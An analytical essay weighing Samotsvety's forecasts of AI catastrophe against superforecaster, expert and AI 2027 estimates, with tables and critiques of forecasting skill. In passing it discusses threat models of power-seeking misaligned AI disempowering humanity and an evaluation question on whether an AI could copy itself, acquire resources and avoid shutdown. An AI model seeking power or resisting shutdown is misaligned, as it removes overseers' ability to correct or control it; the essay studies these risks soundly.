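In October 2024, the team forecast which events might directly kill more than a million people in a single year within a decade. Samotsvety (2024) put the chance for AI at about 10%, below war at 23%, a natural pandemic at 22% and an event not named in the forecast at 21%. The list of individual answers gives a slightly higher figure for war, 25%. The 23% probably includes one more answer, 18%, which is the lowest in the summary table but missing from the list.

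The threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, since a million people are about 0.012% of the world's population. The categories also overlap. If someone used a biological weapon invented by AI during a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of takeover, and it cannot show whether the team had become more or less worried since 2022.

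Six people answered the question about AI, with 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40%. The geometric mean of their odds is 9.7%, whereas a plain average would be 17%. One forecaster explained the calculation step by step. It starts from a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it arrives. Without superintelligence, the chance of so many deaths is 20%. The total is

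0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40,

which matches the highest answer. Another participant wavered between 0.2% and 20% and joked about taking the geometric average, which would be 2%.

Some of the disagreement may have come from different readings of the question. The calculation that gives 40% includes wars fought with AI, but one commenter was unsure whether wars caused by AI should count. In the forum discussion of *how likely are various precursors of existential risk*, a reply to a reader acknowledges that the exercise was in some ways "pretty casual" and that it was easy to imagine a version with 10 or 100 times the effort.

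### What members have forecast since

The October 2024 post still refers readers to the 2022 survey and the 2023 update for the team's views on AI risk and timelines. Several members have since published AI forecasts through other organisations, with different colleagues and methods. Those forecasts show how far some members' views have moved, but they are not Samotsvety's.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario he co-wrote in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and has two endings, one in which AI developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was only their most likely single year for AGI when they published. Their medians were somewhat later, because a forecast can peak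 in one year and still put most of its probability on the years after it.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a slight further shift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

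A much larger update came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately and substantially slowed AI development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

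Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on progress at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

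They then used this to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Most of their simple extrapolations gave the second half of 2027, and one, based on how much AI developers say the technology speeds up their work, gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors. They had not yet worked out why their earlier model had been so far off.

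Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with that position. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report covers the automation of AI research but not the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. That step might be slow if AI companies struggle to collect data on other kinds of work. This is a strong objection to the 35 to 65% estimate, but not to the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI may have contributed less than METR guessed, which would weaken both forecasts.

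Sempere now writes for Sentinel, a catastrophe-prevention group that drew its forecasting team from Samotsvety's top forecasters but publishes under its own name. Sentinel's forecasts often cover short periods. In an April 2026 issue of its weekly newsletter, for example, Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance that a cyberattack or hacking campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year.

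## How much weight the AI forecasts deserve

Samotsvety gave misaligned AI takeover by 2100 a 25% chance, roughly ten times the chance some larger groups of forecasters have given an AI catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. A reader of Lifland's post put the figure on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, at 2 to 2.5%.

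| Forecasters | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 11 members | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | 25% |
| XPT, AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | 12% |
| XPT, superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT, AI experts | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT, superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

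Some of this gap exists because the forecasts cover different events. AI could take control of humanity without killing a tenth of it, and the takeover forecast assumes that no catastrophe happens before APS-AI. But even if only one takeover in four killed that many people, the team's 25% would imply about a 6% chance of that many deaths, three times the superforecasters' figure.

The groups also disagree when the definitions match. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, under almost the same wording as the FTX Foundation's question. Samotsvety had given it 32% by 2042.

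### The case for trusting the team

Lifland argues that the team's members have proved their accuracy and, unlike most forecasters, have studied the arguments about AI. When he defers to others on AI risk, he gives most weight to people with great judgment who have spent a long time forecasting it, such as Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He puts Samotsvety's pooled forecast next, then a pool of superforecasters. He was unsure where to place AI experts who have good judgment but have not spent long on such forecasts.

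He gives little weight to Metaculus because it rewards people for shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast AI there had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. He also discounts surveys of AI researchers, because forecasting is not their job and their answers are often inconsistent. In a 2023 survey, for example, their median date for AI that could match humans at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

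*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which gives Lifland some support. But people may read about safety because they are already worried. Yagudin gave researchers' views more weight than Lifland did, writing that a survey of language-processing researchers had moved him somewhat towards later timelines and lower risk.

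The evidence that the team beats superforecasters is thin. Besides the competition results, Lifland cited two poor superforecaster predictions, one about Covid cases. A reader replied that a few mistakes are easy to find in any group's record, and that a fair test would use questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would welcome a tournament between the two groups. A superforecaster in the same discussion conceded that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to study every question deeply.

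One project did have superforecasters study the arguments. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, agreed to pay Good Judgment $231,000 for superforecasters to review his report, which Samotsvety had also discussed. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other's views as a team, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their answers with Carlsmith's original ones. Each step in his argument assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

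| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS-AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
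| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall forecast | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI would arrive and be hard to align. They gave a much lower final figure because they doubted that its failures would grow into a loss of human control. Their estimates for the first five steps multiply to a 0.5% chance of disempowerment. They separately gave a 1% overall chance of existential catastrophe, which implies about a 2.5% chance of disempowerment, since they thought only 40% of such outcomes would count as existential catastrophes. Almost all of Lifland's colleagues had given at least 5% for disempowerment by 2070. Studying the arguments therefore can't by itself explain why the team's forecasts are higher.

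Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

### Who was asked

The best argument for a larger pool is that a small group of friends may make the same mistakes. Samotsvety acknowledges that recruiting through social connections tilted the group towards effective altruism. To check for bias, Lifland separately pooled the answers of the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety.

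| Question | All 11 | The five |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The five thought powerful AI slightly more likely this century than the whole group did, but considerably less likely to end in disaster. The second difference could have arisen because involvement in the movement made people overestimate the danger, or because people who found the arguments convincing were more likely to get involved.

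The 14% is weak evidence either way, because only three answers remained after the highest and lowest were dropped. Doubling the odds in one of those three could raise the result to 17%. The five had also discussed Carlsmith's report with the rest of the team, so their views were not independent. Still, 14% is more than six times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%, so earlier involvement in the movement cannot explain most of the gap.

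The XPT had a similar imbalance. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and the experts gave much higher estimates of risk. The tournament was otherwise more careful than Samotsvety's survey. Participants wrote out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. For questions about outcomes too far in the future to score, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters who did best at this gave especially low estimates of AI risk, which may reflect good judgment or only knowledge of what their peers believed.

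Participants also disagreed about how serious the discussion was. One said his group barely argued, and another complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. Others had better discussions, particularly in the later stages.

Surveys of larger groups do not always give reassuring results. About 40% of the AI researchers in a survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, who mostly worried about other things. But a person can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about harms AI is already causing.

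### Sempere's doubts

Four months after the survey, one of the 11 Samotsvety forecasters published a long criticism of high estimates, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023). He put the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10% and wrote that estimates of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong. One of his colleagues had put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 91.5%.

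Sempere's main concern was that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, while nobody has put the same effort into the case against. People who think the idea is nonsense usually work on something else rather than spend a career refuting it. A newcomer who weighs the available arguments fairly may therefore find the worried side more convincing only because it has had more practice. Sempere quotes a teammate who compared this to Christian apologetics, where believers have detailed replies to objections that few sceptics have time to develop further.

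Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts. Many of the early arguments were about an AI that pursued a fixed goal with great strategic skill, and he wasn't sure which of them applied to systems trained by deep learning. An argument that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous is also little help in predicting when the danger will start. He therefore favoured measures, such as bunkers, that would help against many kinds of catastrophe.

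A critic replied in the comments that the debate had gone on long enough for people to judge the arguments directly, without guessing at what an equally large community of sceptics might have found. The critic also thought that social pressure outside the community worked even more strongly towards dismissing the danger. Sempere's argument is a reason to lower an estimate, but it can't show by how much. His own estimate of 10% was far above the XPT superforecasters' estimate.

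### Eight weeks of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the XPT materially changed the other's views during four months. Discussion should have brought them closer if they disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's reasons. For a follow-up in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and asked the two groups to find out why they disagreed.

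The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion caused little of this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group, so lack of effort does not explain the sceptics' low figure. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

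The definition of catastrophe explains part of the gap. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left many people alive and the economy growing would not count. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, still far below the worried group's 32%.

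Both groups thought AI would probably become powerful, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed widely about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

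The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

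The study's participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. But it shows that thoughtful people can spend weeks on the same arguments and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100. Samotsvety's long discussions of Carlsmith's report are therefore only modest evidence that its members reached the right answer.

### Whether skill carries over to AI

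Samotsvety won its competition on questions that mostly resolved within 12 months. Later tests of other forecasters suggest that this kind of skill carries over poorly to AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reviews the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

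Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also made large mistakes. In late 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

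These results weaken the argument for preferring a superforecaster pool to Samotsvety, at least on timelines. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the superforecasters' roughly 1% chance of AGI by 2030 with Samotsvety's 31%. The two forecasts used different tests for AGI (the superforecasters were predicting whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say it existed), but rapid progress since then favours the higher number. Todd also judges *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland co-wrote, to be among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it projected.

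A forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The risk depends on the chance that powerful AI arrives and the chance of disaster if it does, and recent progress is mainly evidence about the first. When the XPT organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose to only 1%. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, if AGI arrived by 2070. Under the same assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of any existential catastrophe from AI. Most of the disagreement would have remained even if the superforecasters had been certain that AGI was coming.

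Their mistakes about the speed of AI progress could still be a reason to doubt their judgment of its danger. Someone who expects slow change will also expect society to have time to respond, and that now looks less likely. But the XPT data show no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, though the 38 questions were too few and too varied to rule out a modest link. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030.

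Short-range skill is also becoming easier to obtain. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, the best forecasting bots roughly tied professional forecasters.

### The objection to any number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a trusted model or good judgment. For example, car insurers have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics and thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. People have compared human extinction from AI to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these comparisons shows how likely humans are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

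That leaves judgment, which forecasters normally demonstrate through their record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at one kind of question does not necessarily carry over to a very different kind. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.

They also argue that scores cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never answers below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion events for the better one to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. This overstates the difficulty, because competitors usually answer the same questions and so are scored on the same outcomes. About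 80,000 shared questions would then be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. But INFER scored only 298 questions of any kind.

The lack of comparable events is a bigger problem for Samotsvety's 25% forecast. A forecaster who regularly gave a 25% chance to things that almost never happen would soon have a poor record, so the team probably doesn't do this in general. It could still be badly wrong about AI in particular, and its record on other subjects would not show it.

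Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, based on risk estimates that nobody can justify. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones or to private use of risk estimates. They prefer policies that would help across a range of possible risks and do no harm if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader pointed out that this is a confident claim about a risk they call too uncertain to estimate, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 2% and 25%, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

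### Who has used the forecasts

The known uses of Samotsvety's AI forecasts are mostly private. The FTX Foundation requested three of the 2022 forecasts, but FTX collapsed two months after the team published them, so the foundation had little time to act on them. Epoch AI's *Literature review of TAI timelines* included the team's 2023 timelines, which staff rated the most trustworthy of the forecasts based on judgment rather than a model. The ratings were subjective, and Epoch AI did not necessarily endorse the conclusions.

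The team's reputation is more widely known than its numbers. Scott Alexander endorsed the team in April 2022, before it made the AI forecasts, and based his endorsement on the competition. Extracts collected by Samotsvety show that the same record has given authority to later work on AI. When the *New York Times* described Lifland's work on *AI 2027*, it said he had a record of accurately forecasting world events. In the Vox profile, Jason Matheny wished that government institutions and think tanks would act more like Samotsvety. However, nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until long after people need it.

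The informal presentation has probably limited the forecasts' influence. Dylan Matthews joked in his profile that his job would be easier if the members were senior fellows at an institute, instead of a group with "a vaguely Russian name" who he had to promise were not scammers. A reader of the 2022 AI survey thought nobody could cite a forum post where credentials mattered, and suggested a more polished report. Lifland replied that he disliked academic credentialism but could probably help with funding and review if someone else wanted to write one. Better formatting would make the numbers easier to cite, but checking them would be just as hard without the forecasters' reasons.
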